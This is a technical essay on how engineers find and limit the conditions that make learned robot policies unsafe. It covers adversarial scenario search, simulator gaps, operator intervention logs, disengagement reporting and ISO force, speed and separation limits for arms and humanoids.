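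One language model writes four scenarios at a time, each with a layout and a written description. A second model criticises them and the first revises them. The York team used two different models because a single model was biased towards its own work. The simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, hits obstacles more than 24 times, or misses more than a quarter of the tiles on average, the framework generates similar scenarios. Otherwise it generates scenarios unlike the recent ones. The whole process runs on a laptop.

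Afterwards, engineers group the scenarios with bad scores and look for themes in their descriptions. Two of the three worst scenarios had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point. In the worst, the robot hit obstacles 89 times in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of them. The York team records the cluster as the triggering condition and the robot's tendency to freeze or oscillate as the "functional gap", which is roughly what ISO calls a functional insufficiency. A second entry links the robot's lack of a rear-facing lidar to tiles it can reach only by reversing.

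These entries are closer than a deformed mesh to what clause 7 of the standard requires. They are still hypotheses, because the York team kept no detailed logs of the robot's actions to confirm what went wrong. The team also assumes that running out of time is a safety risk, because a stuck robot may oscillate and hit something.

The team compared 512 scenarios from the framework with 512 from each of two random generators, running every scenario 50 times. The robot succeeded less often and hit more obstacles in the framework's scenarios than in the random ones, where it succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs.

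Some of that difference may be due to crowding. The language model usually used ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, whereas the random generators used any number up to the maximum. A fairer comparison would have used equally full random layouts. The framework also covered less of the range of possible layouts and tended to place obstacles in eight directions from the centre. The York team therefore recommends it as a supplement to random generation.

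All of this concerns navigation rather than contact. The framework can work with other simulators, so it could be connected to one with a gripper, but its results so far don't show how well language models would propose conditions such as slippery mugs or shifting loads.

### Searching for harm

A search that rewards task failure may return many harmless failures. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for unsafe behaviour instead. It starts with a harmless scene that a vision-language-action model normally handles, keeps the instruction unchanged, and adds one object, such as a knife. Unsafe behaviour can be a single event, an event that happens too many times, or two events in a dangerous order.

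The search first records the gripper's path in the harmless scene and places the new object where the gripper travels, grasps or moves back and forth. After each run, it finds the point on the path closest to the object or, if the aim is to make the robot pick the object up, the nearest point where the gripper closed. It then moves the object one centimetre towards that point and runs the policy again, stopping when the unsafe behaviour occurs. The original task must remain possible throughout.

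Within ten rounds, this produced unsafe behaviour in all six models, from 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. Models that were better at their ordinary tasks were usually less safe in this test. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks compared with OpenVLA's 76.5%, but behaved unsafely in 90.5% of cases. This is probably because a weak policy often fails before it gets near the dangerous object.

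Many of the unsafe runs still completed the task. In one group of scenarios, π0.5 behaved unsafely in 96.3% of episodes and completed the task in 85.1%, so it did both in at least 81% of episodes.

The 95.5% overstates the chance of unsafe behaviour in a given scene, because the search gets several tries and stops at the first unsafe one. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the scenes found for π0.5 on the same model, 59.3% of single attempts were unsafe. Scenes found for one model also led to unsafe behaviour in the others, in 38% to 69% of single attempts. This makes them more reusable than conditions specific to one network.

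Zhang and colleagues tested a real arm by placing a knife on the object it was meant to pick up, or cups along its path. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. They also used the simulated failures to train a monitor that stops the robot when it detects danger. The monitor reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it had been trained on, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two others.

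An analyst could easily have listed "knife lying on the target object" or "many obstacles near the start". For these conditions, the search mainly adds evidence that the policy misbehaves, and how often. The deformed plugs better support the claim that a search finds conditions nobody would list.

### What the simulator leaves out

A search can vary only what its simulator represents, and this can hide a triggering condition. *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this, although the work was meant to produce better training data, not to find triggering conditions. The researchers trained a two-armed robot in simulation to turn a large cardboard box and to pass a bar. During training, they varied the box's mass between 0.5 and 3 kg and its coefficient of friction between 0.8 and 1.2.

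In one of the box tasks, the policy succeeded in 93% of simulated runs and 82% of real ones. With 40 runs of each kind, the gap is about four runs and could be chance. The real failures are more informative. In every real task, the most common failure was an object slipping unexpectedly. Dai and colleagues attribute this mainly to friction and to real surfaces giving under load. The simulated box was perfectly rigid, but real cardboard compresses under the robot's hands and its edges become rounded, which lowers the effective friction and changes the direction of the contact forces.

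A search over the simulated friction coefficients, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, would have missed it. Suppose the robot holds a 3 kg box between its palms, pressing with 20 newtons on each side. The box weighs 29.4 newtons, so the grip needs a coefficient of friction of at least 0.74. Every simulated value is above that, so the search would find no failure however long it ran. But the real box would fall if the cardboard gave way and the effective coefficient dropped to 0.7.

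Engineers could widen the range to include 0.7, but they would need a reason to suspect that value. A wider range also would not reproduce the changed direction of the forces, which requires a simulator that models soft materials. Such simulators are usually slower, which matters when a search needs thousands of runs.

The close match between simulated and real plugs is encouraging mainly for rigid objects. Goel and colleagues printed their shapes in hard plastic, which behaves much as a rigid-body simulator assumes. They caution that other tasks and objects may not transfer as well. Morgan and colleagues tested a wider set of changes on a real arm and found only a moderate match.

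Simulators can also cause false alarms. A search for the lowest success rate tends to find any flaw in the simulator that makes the robot fail, such as two objects overlapping in a way that real ones cannot. Zhang and colleagues reject physically impossible placements for this reason. A few real trials will usually expose a false alarm, so it does little harm. A condition that the simulation misses is worse, because nothing in the results would lead anyone to look for it. The condition behind a simulated failure remains a potential triggering condition until someone reproduces the failure on a real robot.

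### How likely a discovered condition is

A search finds conditions in which the policy performs badly, whether or not they ever occur in use. Manufacturers make USB plugs to a standard, so a plug with a CrashShape may never exist outside the laboratory, but many kitchens contain a squeezed mustard bottle. Goel and colleagues limit how far the handles can move, which restricts how much a shape can differ from the original but does not show how common that shape is. For example, a two-millimetre change is ordinary for a soft bottle but very unusual for a moulded plug.

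ISO distinguishes between the occurrence of a triggering condition and exposure to a scenario in which the hazard can lead to harm. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* combines the two in an upper bound on the probability of a given harm:

*P*(*H*) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) · *P*(*B* | *T*) · *P*(*E* | *B*, *T*) · *P*(*H* | *E*, *B*, *T*)

Here *T* is a triggering condition, *B* a hazardous behaviour, *E* a hazardous event (the hazard arising in a situation where it can do damage) and *H* the harm. The sum runs over all known combinations of *T*, *B* and *E*, and the bound assumes the harm has no other cause.

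Suppose a search finds that an arm drops dented paint tins 70% of the time. The search doesn't measure how common dented tins are. If one tin in 500 is dented, someone's foot is under the arm in 5% of the drops, and 30% of those cases cause an injury, then dented tins cause 0.002 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.3 injuries per lift, or about one in 48,000 lifts. A stranger deformation that occurs once in ten million lifts adds at most one injury per ten million lifts.

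The factors also depend on each other. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO requires developers to account for the dependence between encountering a triggering condition and being in a particular scenario. For example, a robot is more likely to encounter a wet floor when someone is mopping it, so a person is nearby. Multiplying the average frequency of wet floors by the average frequency of people would underestimate the risk. Exposure also depends on the robot's decisions, since an arm that leaves dented tins for a person to lift rarely encounters that triggering condition.

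A low average does not always make a condition acceptable. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* quotes clause 7 as also requiring that no known scenario could pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. For a household robot, the equivalent of those road users might be a family that always buys the one brand of bottle the robot drops. The standard permits a qualitative judgement for all of this and does not require numbers.

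For object shapes, engineers could estimate *P*(*T*) by measuring a sample of the objects in use. If none of 1,500 used tins has a dent deep enough to cause failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 500 tins have one. They first need to know how deep that is. The robot has practically no chance of meeting the exact shape that a search returned, so engineers need to find the whole region of similar shapes that also cause failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a way to map such a region with a statistical model and then bound the probability of failure.

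Importance sampling lets a search concentrate on failures and still estimate how often they would occur in normal use. Each run gets a weight equal to its scenario's probability in use divided by its probability in the search. Suppose one in 500 tins is dented in normal use, but half are dented in the search. Each run with a dented tin then gets a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004. If 35 of the 50 dented tins fall in 100 simulated lifts and none of the 50 undented ones do, the estimated failure rate is 35 × 0.004/100, or 0.14%. This matches the direct calculation, which multiplies the share of tins that are dented by the share of dented tins that fall (0.002 × 0.7).

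Searching for failures saves many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict which scenarios will cause failure and samples those more often. Its simulated four-legged robot fails in only 3.58 of every 10,000 runs, so random testing would need about 2,800 runs to find each failure.

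An estimate can also be unreliable because a few heavily weighted runs dominate it. A common remedy is to draw a fraction ε of the runs from the distribution in normal use, so that no weight can exceed 1/ε. Even so, when He and colleagues tested a real arm picking up a banana, their 50 weighted trials gave only as much information as about 12 ordinary ones. They estimate that retraining and switching between the old and new policies reduced the failure rate from 11.15% to 3.72%, but the equivalent of 12 trials is too few to establish either figure with much precision.

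The weights also require the probability of each scenario occurring in use. He et al. assume these probabilities, which is enough to compare two policies but does not show how often a robot in someone's kitchen will fail. For cars, Reichenbächer et al. model driving scenarios statistically with data from production vehicles. A comparable estimate for robots would need records of the objects, loads and surfaces that robots encounter in use, which a simulator cannot supply.

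## The case for learning conditions from operation

Robots in operation encounter real objects, loads and surfaces as often as they actually occur. If damp softens the cardboard boxes in a warehouse, a robot working there will pick up soft boxes, even if no analyst listed them and no simulator models them. Real use is the only test certain to include the unknown hazardous scenarios that matter.

Operation can also show where those scenarios are. Many learned robots work under a supervisor who can take over, correct or stop them. Each intervention marks a moment when someone thought the robot was going wrong. In *Mulligan* (2026), the robot and its operator together completed 98% of 1,009 supervised attempts at three real tasks, although the policies began with low success rates on their own. Without a record of the takeovers, that result would make the robot look nearly perfect and would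 not show where it needed help.

Such records fit the field monitoring that clause 13 requires. The clause covers topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe this process as feeding back into the earlier SOTIF activities. Reichenbächer and colleagues would also use field experience to analyse the operational design domain and use cases. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers monitoring essential and warns that triggering events may have a heavy tail, with so many rare kinds that finding enough of them before release could be unaffordable.

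### Retraining on takeovers

Robot developers mostly collect interventions to improve the policy, not to identify triggering conditions. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, Sirius, and reports tests on tasks such as inserting gears and packing coffee pods. An operator watches the robot and takes over when it makes a mistake or is about to. Sirius sorts the recorded actions into four classes: demonstrations, the robot's own actions, the operator's corrections, and the robot's actions just before a takeover.

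Corrections make up a small part of the data but get half the weight in retraining. If they are 10% of the samples, each counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. The last 15 actions before a takeover get no weight. They take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time, so they probably include the mistake. After three rounds of retraining, the policies outperformed the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real arms, and the operator had to intervene less.

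Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied a related method to a large vision-language-action model at the company Physical Intelligence. It has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, sometimes with an operator who corrects it, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
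3. The developers retrain the policy on all the data, with a label on each action that says whether it was good or bad. In use, the robot always gets the "good" label, so it imitates the better actions.

The labels come from the value function. If *N* steps of motion reduce the predicted remaining time from *R* to *R*′ steps, their advantage is *R* − *R*′ − *N*. The label is "good" if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task. Operator corrections are always labeled "good".

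The robot practised assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. Its hourly output doubled, and it folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit. On some of the hardest tasks, the method roughly halved the failure rate. Without interventions, the robot learned from two rounds of 600 attempts to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts. Amin and colleagues describe interventions as disruptive and uneven in quality, and more useful for fixing large mistakes than for refining details.

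These are gains in task success, and most of the remaining box failures happened because the robot ran out of time. The value function could still help a safety engineer, because its prediction worsens when the robot makes a mistake, even if nobody intervenes. The engineer could start reviewing recordings where the prediction drops suddenly. But the prediction would not change if the robot swung a box past someone's head without delaying the task.

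### What an intervention log must contain

A log kept only for training may lack the evidence that matters most for SOTIF, because training uses good actions to copy and a SOTIF analyst has to study the circumstances of bad ones. Sirius ignores the two seconds before a takeover, which are probably the most informative for finding a triggering condition. To save memory, Liu and colleagues also tried deleting the attempts with the fewest interventions first. On one task they kept only 500 of more than 3,000 attempts, and the policy did at least as well as with all of them. But if the uneventful attempts are deleted, a SOTIF analyst can't calculate how often a condition occurs without causing trouble.

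*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, describes a more useful format that stores each successful attempt in full and records for every frame whether the policy or a person was in control. The researchers exclude the first steps of each takeover from the training data but keep them in the stored recording. A SOTIF log would also have to keep the failed attempts.

The following table lists what else it should contain, with constructed entries for a robot that is losing its grip on a paint tin.

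| Entry | Why engineers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds before the takeover | Operators react late | Tin starts to tilt 1.8 seconds earlier |
| Forces | Cameras do not show weight or grip | Load of 69 newtons, 60 newtons per finger |
| Exact instruction | Wording can affect the policy | "Put the paint away" |
| Hardware state | Worn parts can look like a hard task | Fingertip pads in use for 900 hours |
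| Operator's reason | Separates danger from impatience | "Slipping", not "too slow" |
| Site and policy version | Both can change the failures | Warehouse B, version 14 |

It is not obvious how many seconds of data to keep from before a failure. *FailPoint-X* (2026) marks the start of a failure as an interval, because people may be unable to name the exact moment even when the result is clear. Thirty seconds would easily cover a two-second reaction, but errors can build up, so it might not include a poor grasp a minute earlier that led to a slip.

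The log should also let engineers test what the robot would have done without the takeover. They restore the recorded situation, let the policy continue alone, and repeat this because the policy's motions vary from run to run. If the robot drops the tin in 40 of 50 replays, the takeover probably prevented an accident. If it recovers every time, the operator was probably being cautious.

In *FailPoint-X*, operators took over from situations restored at ten randomly chosen moments within each failure interval. They completed the task in 88.8% of attempts, so most of these situations were still recoverable. The same starting points would also work for replaying the policy.

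Nobody can restore a real kitchen exactly, so a replay usually requires a simulator. Engineers would need the recorded forces to estimate the tin's mass and friction for the simulation. Running the policy on the recorded camera images is simpler but shows only its next few motions, because the later images no longer match once the robot would have moved differently.

### Published intervention rates

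A few companies now publish figures from commercial work. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports results from two of the company's customers. The robot maker Weave had half as many interventions and 42% fewer missed grasps when the model's early training included Weave's data. Ultra's robot packed customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Those minutes could be one long intervention or a hundred ten-second ones, which would have very different implications for safety.

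*I3L* defines these measures more precisely. Let *h*ₜ be 1 if a person controls the robot in frame *t* and 0 otherwise. For a recording of *T* frames, *I3L* (2026) calculates

takeovers = *h*₀ + Σ (1 − *h*ₜ₋₁)*h*ₜ

intervention share = (1/*T*) Σ *h*ₜ

The first formula counts each time control passes from the robot to a person. The sequence 0011100110, where 1 marks human control, has two takeovers and a 50% share of time under human control. If the operator had kept control during the short gap, the sequence would be 0011111110, with one takeover and a 70% share, although the robot's behaviour before the first takeover would be the same. *AURA* (2026) found this effect in tests of a navigation system, where longer takeovers meant fewer takeovers but more time under human control.

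System design also affects the intervention rate. *ARMADA* (2025) reduced its rate by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. However, ARMADA started with more interventions because of a rewinding step, so it had more room to improve.

Setting a target for the intervention rate can also affect that rate. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a humanoid that loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. According to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, Figure counted human interventions and set a target of zero. That target is reasonable for a product, but it could make operators reluctant to intervene, which would make the log weaker evidence.

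### What operators miss

People also intervene for reasons other than danger. In the experiments for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. According to a reference estimate of action quality, their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases.

This suggests that takeovers are better evidence of slow failures than of fast ones. A robot that cannot find a drawer handle stalls, and the operator takes over. A robot carrying a wet paint tin makes normal progress until the tin slips, and the tin then falls one metre in 0.45 seconds. An operator with a two-second reaction time cannot prevent that. The log might record a later takeover to pick up the tin, or nothing if the robot carries on.

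Operators also differ in when they intervene. Liu and colleagues used one operator per task and acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk. A nervous operator may stop an arm that a more confident one would let continue, even if it would have missed the shelf by five centimetres. *I3L* calculates each operator's cumulative intervention share, which at least makes such differences visible. Replays can then show which early takeovers were unnecessary.

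Hazards that nobody notices are a more serious problem, because they leave no record. One operator often supervises several robots. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), one person supervised four, which together produced 600 recorded attempts in six to seven hours, or about one every 40 seconds. An operator helping one robot could easily miss another robot's arm passing close to a colleague.

Two measures would reduce this bias. The robot can save a recording when it measures a sudden loss of load or an unexpected contact force. Reviewers can also watch a random sample of recordings in which nobody intervened. If they review 300 hours and find no hazardous behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs less than once per 100 unsupervised hours, assuming that they would recognise it and that events are independent. Rarer hazards would require a larger sample.

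### California's disengagement reports

California's reports on self-driving car tests show why such counts need careful use. Since 2014, the state has required companies to report each year how often a safety driver took control during testing because of a technology failure or another concern. The latest reports cover more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cautions in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They also exclude driving under a deployment permit, so they do not cover cars in commercial use.

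People have nevertheless treated the figures as a safety score. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog criticised Nuro because the company's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The average could have fallen because the software became worse, but also because Nuro tested on harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful, and the figure alone does not show which.

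California has dropped the requirement. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had to report even precautionary and routine takeovers, which "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV adopted the replacement on 28 April 2026 and announced it in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies testing with a safety driver to file monthly reports of takeovers made in response to a system failure, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. Each report gives the time, place and cause in plain language, with categories such as software, weather and road surface. The DMV may ask for up to 30 seconds of earlier sensor data. Companies must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have caused no harm. The same rule would be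 sensible for robot logs, because a replay can help classify a takeover but may be wrong.

The old definition was too broad for SOTIF, and the new one may be too narrow. The new one defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, but SOTIF concerns danger without a malfunction. Suppose a driver takes over because a car with no faults is about to brake too late on a curve. This might count as a system failure because the definition includes "degraded or inhibited" performance, but a company could argue that the car was working as built. The company's safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough, must separately describe its evidence for SOTIF.

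The new rules also require reports of hard braking. The DMV's February proposal defined this as slowing by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This measure does not depend on whether a driver decides to take over. A robot equivalent might be a gripper losing more than half its load while carrying it.

### Estimating what remains unseen

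A log can also help estimate how much it has not yet captured. In *Good–Turing estimation*, the share of observations whose type has occurred only once estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine-learning systems in use. With *f*₁ types seen once among *n* observations, the estimate is

*P*(next type is new) ≈ *f*₁/*n*

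Suppose a team has logged 400 interventions and sorted them by cause, such as "wet mug slips" or "sleeve catches on gripper". Twelve of the causes occur only once. The chance that the next intervention has a new cause is then about 12/400, or 3%, because an intervention picked at random from the log has a cause not found among the other 399 only if it is one of those 12.

If the robot needs 0.2 interventions per hour, the team can expect 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 new types per hour, or about one every 167 hours. The count of 12 is subject to chance, and treating it as Poisson gives a rough range of 1.5% to 5% for the 3% probability.

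The estimate assumes that the interventions are independent and come from a fixed distribution of types. A leaking dishwasher could break the first assumption by causing ten wet-mug slips in one afternoon. These slips increase *n* without increasing the number of types seen only once, so the estimate is too low.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team defines a type. Pal and colleagues tested this with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 activities by sensor angle and intensity of movement into 44 and then 78 categories, and the share of the data in thinly covered categories rose. If the team with 400 interventions split "wet mug slips" by mug shape and floor, it might have 60 types seen once, and the estimate would rise to 15% even though the robot had not changed.

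Because seeing a type of intervention once may not be enough to understand it, Pal and colleagues also estimate the probability of types seen fewer than a chosen number of times, and suggest weighting each type by its consequences. The weighting is important for SOTIF because a new type of intervention could involve anything from a dropped sponge to a burn. None of these estimates covers hazards that never lead to an intervention.

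The assumption of a fixed distribution fails when the robot moves to a new site. An estimate from a warehouse does not apply to a café, where the objects and people are different. The team would need to start a new log there, which would contain fewer interventions and probably give a higher estimate at first.

Retraining breaks it in a less obvious way. Suppose the developers fix some common problems, so a new policy needs only 0.1 interventions per hour, but the unseen problems remain. New types still appear at 0.006 per hour, so they now make up 6% of interventions. A team that multiplied the old 3% by the new rate would get 0.003 per hour, half the true value. The new policy may also fail in ways the old one never did. Replaying old interventions with the new policy can show which known problems remain, but it won't reveal these new failures.

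Even if nothing changes, the remaining types can take a long time to find. If there were 300 rare types, each causing one in 10,000 interventions, a log with 12 types seen once would be expected, and about 288 types would still be unseen. After another 10,000 interventions, which would take 50,000 robot-hours, about 106 would remain. A fleet of 100 robots could do this in 500 hours each, but people would be working near them when the 182 types found in that time first occurred.

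## The case for limiting force, speed and contact instead of listing conditions

A rare failure injures nobody if the robot is moving slowly, pressing lightly or far enough away. Some safety engineers therefore focus less on finding what makes a policy fail and more on limiting what the robot can physically do. An arm can directly hurt someone in only a few ways, mainly by hitting, crushing or cutting, even though its policy can fail in countless ways. A separate safety function that limits speed and force and enforces a minimum distance protects people whether the policy was misled by a dented tin or a striped tablecloth. It also works for conditions in area 3, which nobody has found yet.

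Michael Bearman, the safety chief of the warehouse-automation company Vecna Robotics, makes this case in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. He would let AI choose a robot's route, but an independent layer would decide whether the robot stops before it reaches a worker. That layer would have "defined, verifiable logic", monitor proximity and speed, and still work when the AI's perception is wrong.

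Such a layer is easier to check than a policy because a team can drive the robot towards a dummy and measure where it stops. The result remains valid after developers retrain the policy, as long as the hardware and the safety function stay the same, whereas a list of triggering conditions would need checking again.

Engineers rate the reliability of a safety function by its performance level. Level d, a common requirement for robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This figure covers faults but not functional insufficiencies, so a laser scanner that meets level d can still miss someone leaning over a table if it scans only at ankle height.

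### Keeping a safe distance

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. Its second part absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists three ways to share a workspace: a person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can keep its distance (speed and separation monitoring), or the robot can touch people within set limits (power and force limiting). In September 2026 the EU recognised the new edition under its Machinery Directive, so manufacturers who follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

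In separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before the two can meet. The distance has to allow for the person's movement as well as the robot's. In simplified form it is

*S* = *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *C*

where *u* is the person's speed, *v* the robot's speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking deceleration and *C* an allowance for measurement error.

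For example, a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² travels 0.2 metres before it starts to brake and 0.25 metres while braking. It therefore takes 0.45 metres and 0.7 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 metres. With 0.1 metres for measurement error, the robot must begin its stop when the person is 1.67 metres away.

*Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026) gives simpler rules for a mobile robot. Its distance from any person must exceed its braking distance, and its speed must not exceed 1 m/s within two metres of someone or 0.5 m/s within one metre. The robot in the example would satisfy these rules at 1 m/s with a person 1.2 metres away. But if that person kept walking towards it, it would still be moving when the person reached it.

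The required distance also depends on floor friction. If spilled oil reduces the coefficient of friction to about 0.1, the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², and the distance grows to about 2.7 metres. Low friction therefore remains a triggering condition even for one that never touches anyone, unless engineers calculate the distance for the most slippery floor the robot could encounter.

### Limiting force and pressure

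Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to cause injury. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps a body part that cannot.

Speed matters most in transient contact. Suppose an arm with effective mass *m* hits a body part that yields like a spring of stiffness *k*. If all the arm's kinetic energy goes into compressing the spring, then ½*mv*² = *F*²/2*k*, so the peak force is *F* = *v*√(*km*), and halving the speed halves the force. When an arm clamps a hand, the motors keep pressing after the arm stops, so even a very slow arm can crush the hand unless motor force is also limited. The standard's reduced-speed function, which caps movement at 250 mm/s, is therefore not enough by itself.

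IBF Solutions explains that force limits usually matter for broad or padded surfaces, and pressure limits for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece. The calculation therefore has to include the held object. An arm's effective mass of 4 kg rises to 4.5 kg when it carries an empty half-kilogram paint tin and to 11 kg when it carries a full seven-kilogram one. At the same speed, the full tin hits about 56% harder. A knife adds almost no mass but concentrates the force on a tiny area. The robot that Zhang and colleagues induced to pick up a knife could have stayed within a force limit set for its padded fingers and still cut someone.

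Industrial engineers can usually do this because they know what the robot will carry. For example, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* has a clause on entering the payload. A household robot that picks up whatever is on the table would have to measure its load or assume it is holding the heaviest and sharpest object it might pick up.

### Robots that have to touch things

At the Automate trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, while humanoids are valuable because they touch things (Tech Briefs, 2025). "If your safety principle is never touch anything," she said, touching things becomes very hard. She distinguished collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can handle the same object at once, from cooperative safety, where they share a space but not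 the objects. She said no humanoid yet offered even cooperative safety.

A wheeled robot can avoid people by treating everything its scanner detects as an obstacle. A humanoid that handles boxes cannot do this, because it has to reach for a box while avoiding the hand beside it. A safety function that keeps the humanoid away from people must therefore be able to tell a person from an object. A force limit works without making that distinction, but a grip too weak to hurt a trapped finger may also be too weak to hold a full paint tin.

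Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a fifth-generation robot that uses AI to detect people as part of its safety design, with a dedicated computer running the detection. Bearman warns against this use of AI because nobody can fully predict how an AI-based safety system will behave. The detector also has its own triggering conditions, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet. Agility accepts this and says that developers should measure how well such models perform, identify why they fail and watch for unanticipated conditions, which is close to what SOTIF requires.

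Finding the detector's triggering conditions is still easier than finding those of the whole policy. The detector has only one task, and there is already much SOTIF literature on how cameras and lidars in cars miss pedestrians. The objects, instructions and movements that confuse the policy matter less, as long as the detector works independently of it.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

Most of these protections end by stopping the robot. A wheeled robot that loses power stays where it is, but a two-legged one falls. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average humanoid at 66 kg and 163 cm tall, and warns that one could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

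A speed limit does little about falls. A 66 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has 33 joules of kinetic energy, but it releases about 520 joules if it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. A falling robot can also hit someone nearly its own height away, so a person outside its stopping distance may still be within reach of its fall.

An earlier version of Agility's robot Digit relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and it fell when communication failed. The company then moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

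That rating does not guarantee that the robot stays upright. A category 1 stop works only if something keeps the robot balanced while it slows down. If a learned policy does the balancing, the safety function depends on the component it was supposed to be independent of. A separate, conventionally engineered balance controller would avoid this dependence, but it still could not recover from some states. Sun and colleagues' test of whether a state is stoppable applies to both designs.

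Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, can also lower itself. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the company's release of 15 September 2026, which lists the robot's responses to people as avoiding them, stopping or "assuming a seated position". Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. Sitting down is a sensible way to address falling because the robot lowers itself most of the way under control. But sitting takes time, so the robot has to detect people early, and someone who comes round a corner may reach it while it is still standing.

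Digit 5 is meant to work without the barriers that earlier models needed. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable near people than wheeled ones, and a bigger safety risk. It also mentions more than 65,000 hours of operation. Because the earlier models worked behind barriers, those hours are useful evidence about falls and dropped loads but weak evidence about how safe the robot is for someone beside it.

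### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO 10218 was not written for such robots. Prather and Keller note that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without power. The second part of ISO 10218 also excludes hazards that arise from moving a robot on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025).

A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, with further drafts and votes required before publication. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels and arms. The draft addresses significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A later second part will cover integrating these robots into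 particular applications.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover a humanoid in a home. ISO points to other standards for that case, such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, severe conditions such as freezers, and hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid.

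China may regulate more broadly. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report for the news agency Xinhua that the industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one each on mechanical and electrical safety. Because these standards are only planned, they do not yet specify how a humanoid should stop.

### Conditions that defeat the limits

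Limits on a robot's force, speed and contact do not apply to an object once it leaves the gripper. Suppose an arm carries a full seven-kilogram paint tin one metre above the floor at no more than 250 mm/s. If the tin slips, it lands at 4.4 m/s with 69 joules of energy, however slowly the arm was moving. IBF Solutions notes that under the new ISO 10218, a normal stop must not, for example, release the load unintentionally, but this requirement does not prevent a drop if the tin is too slippery to hold.

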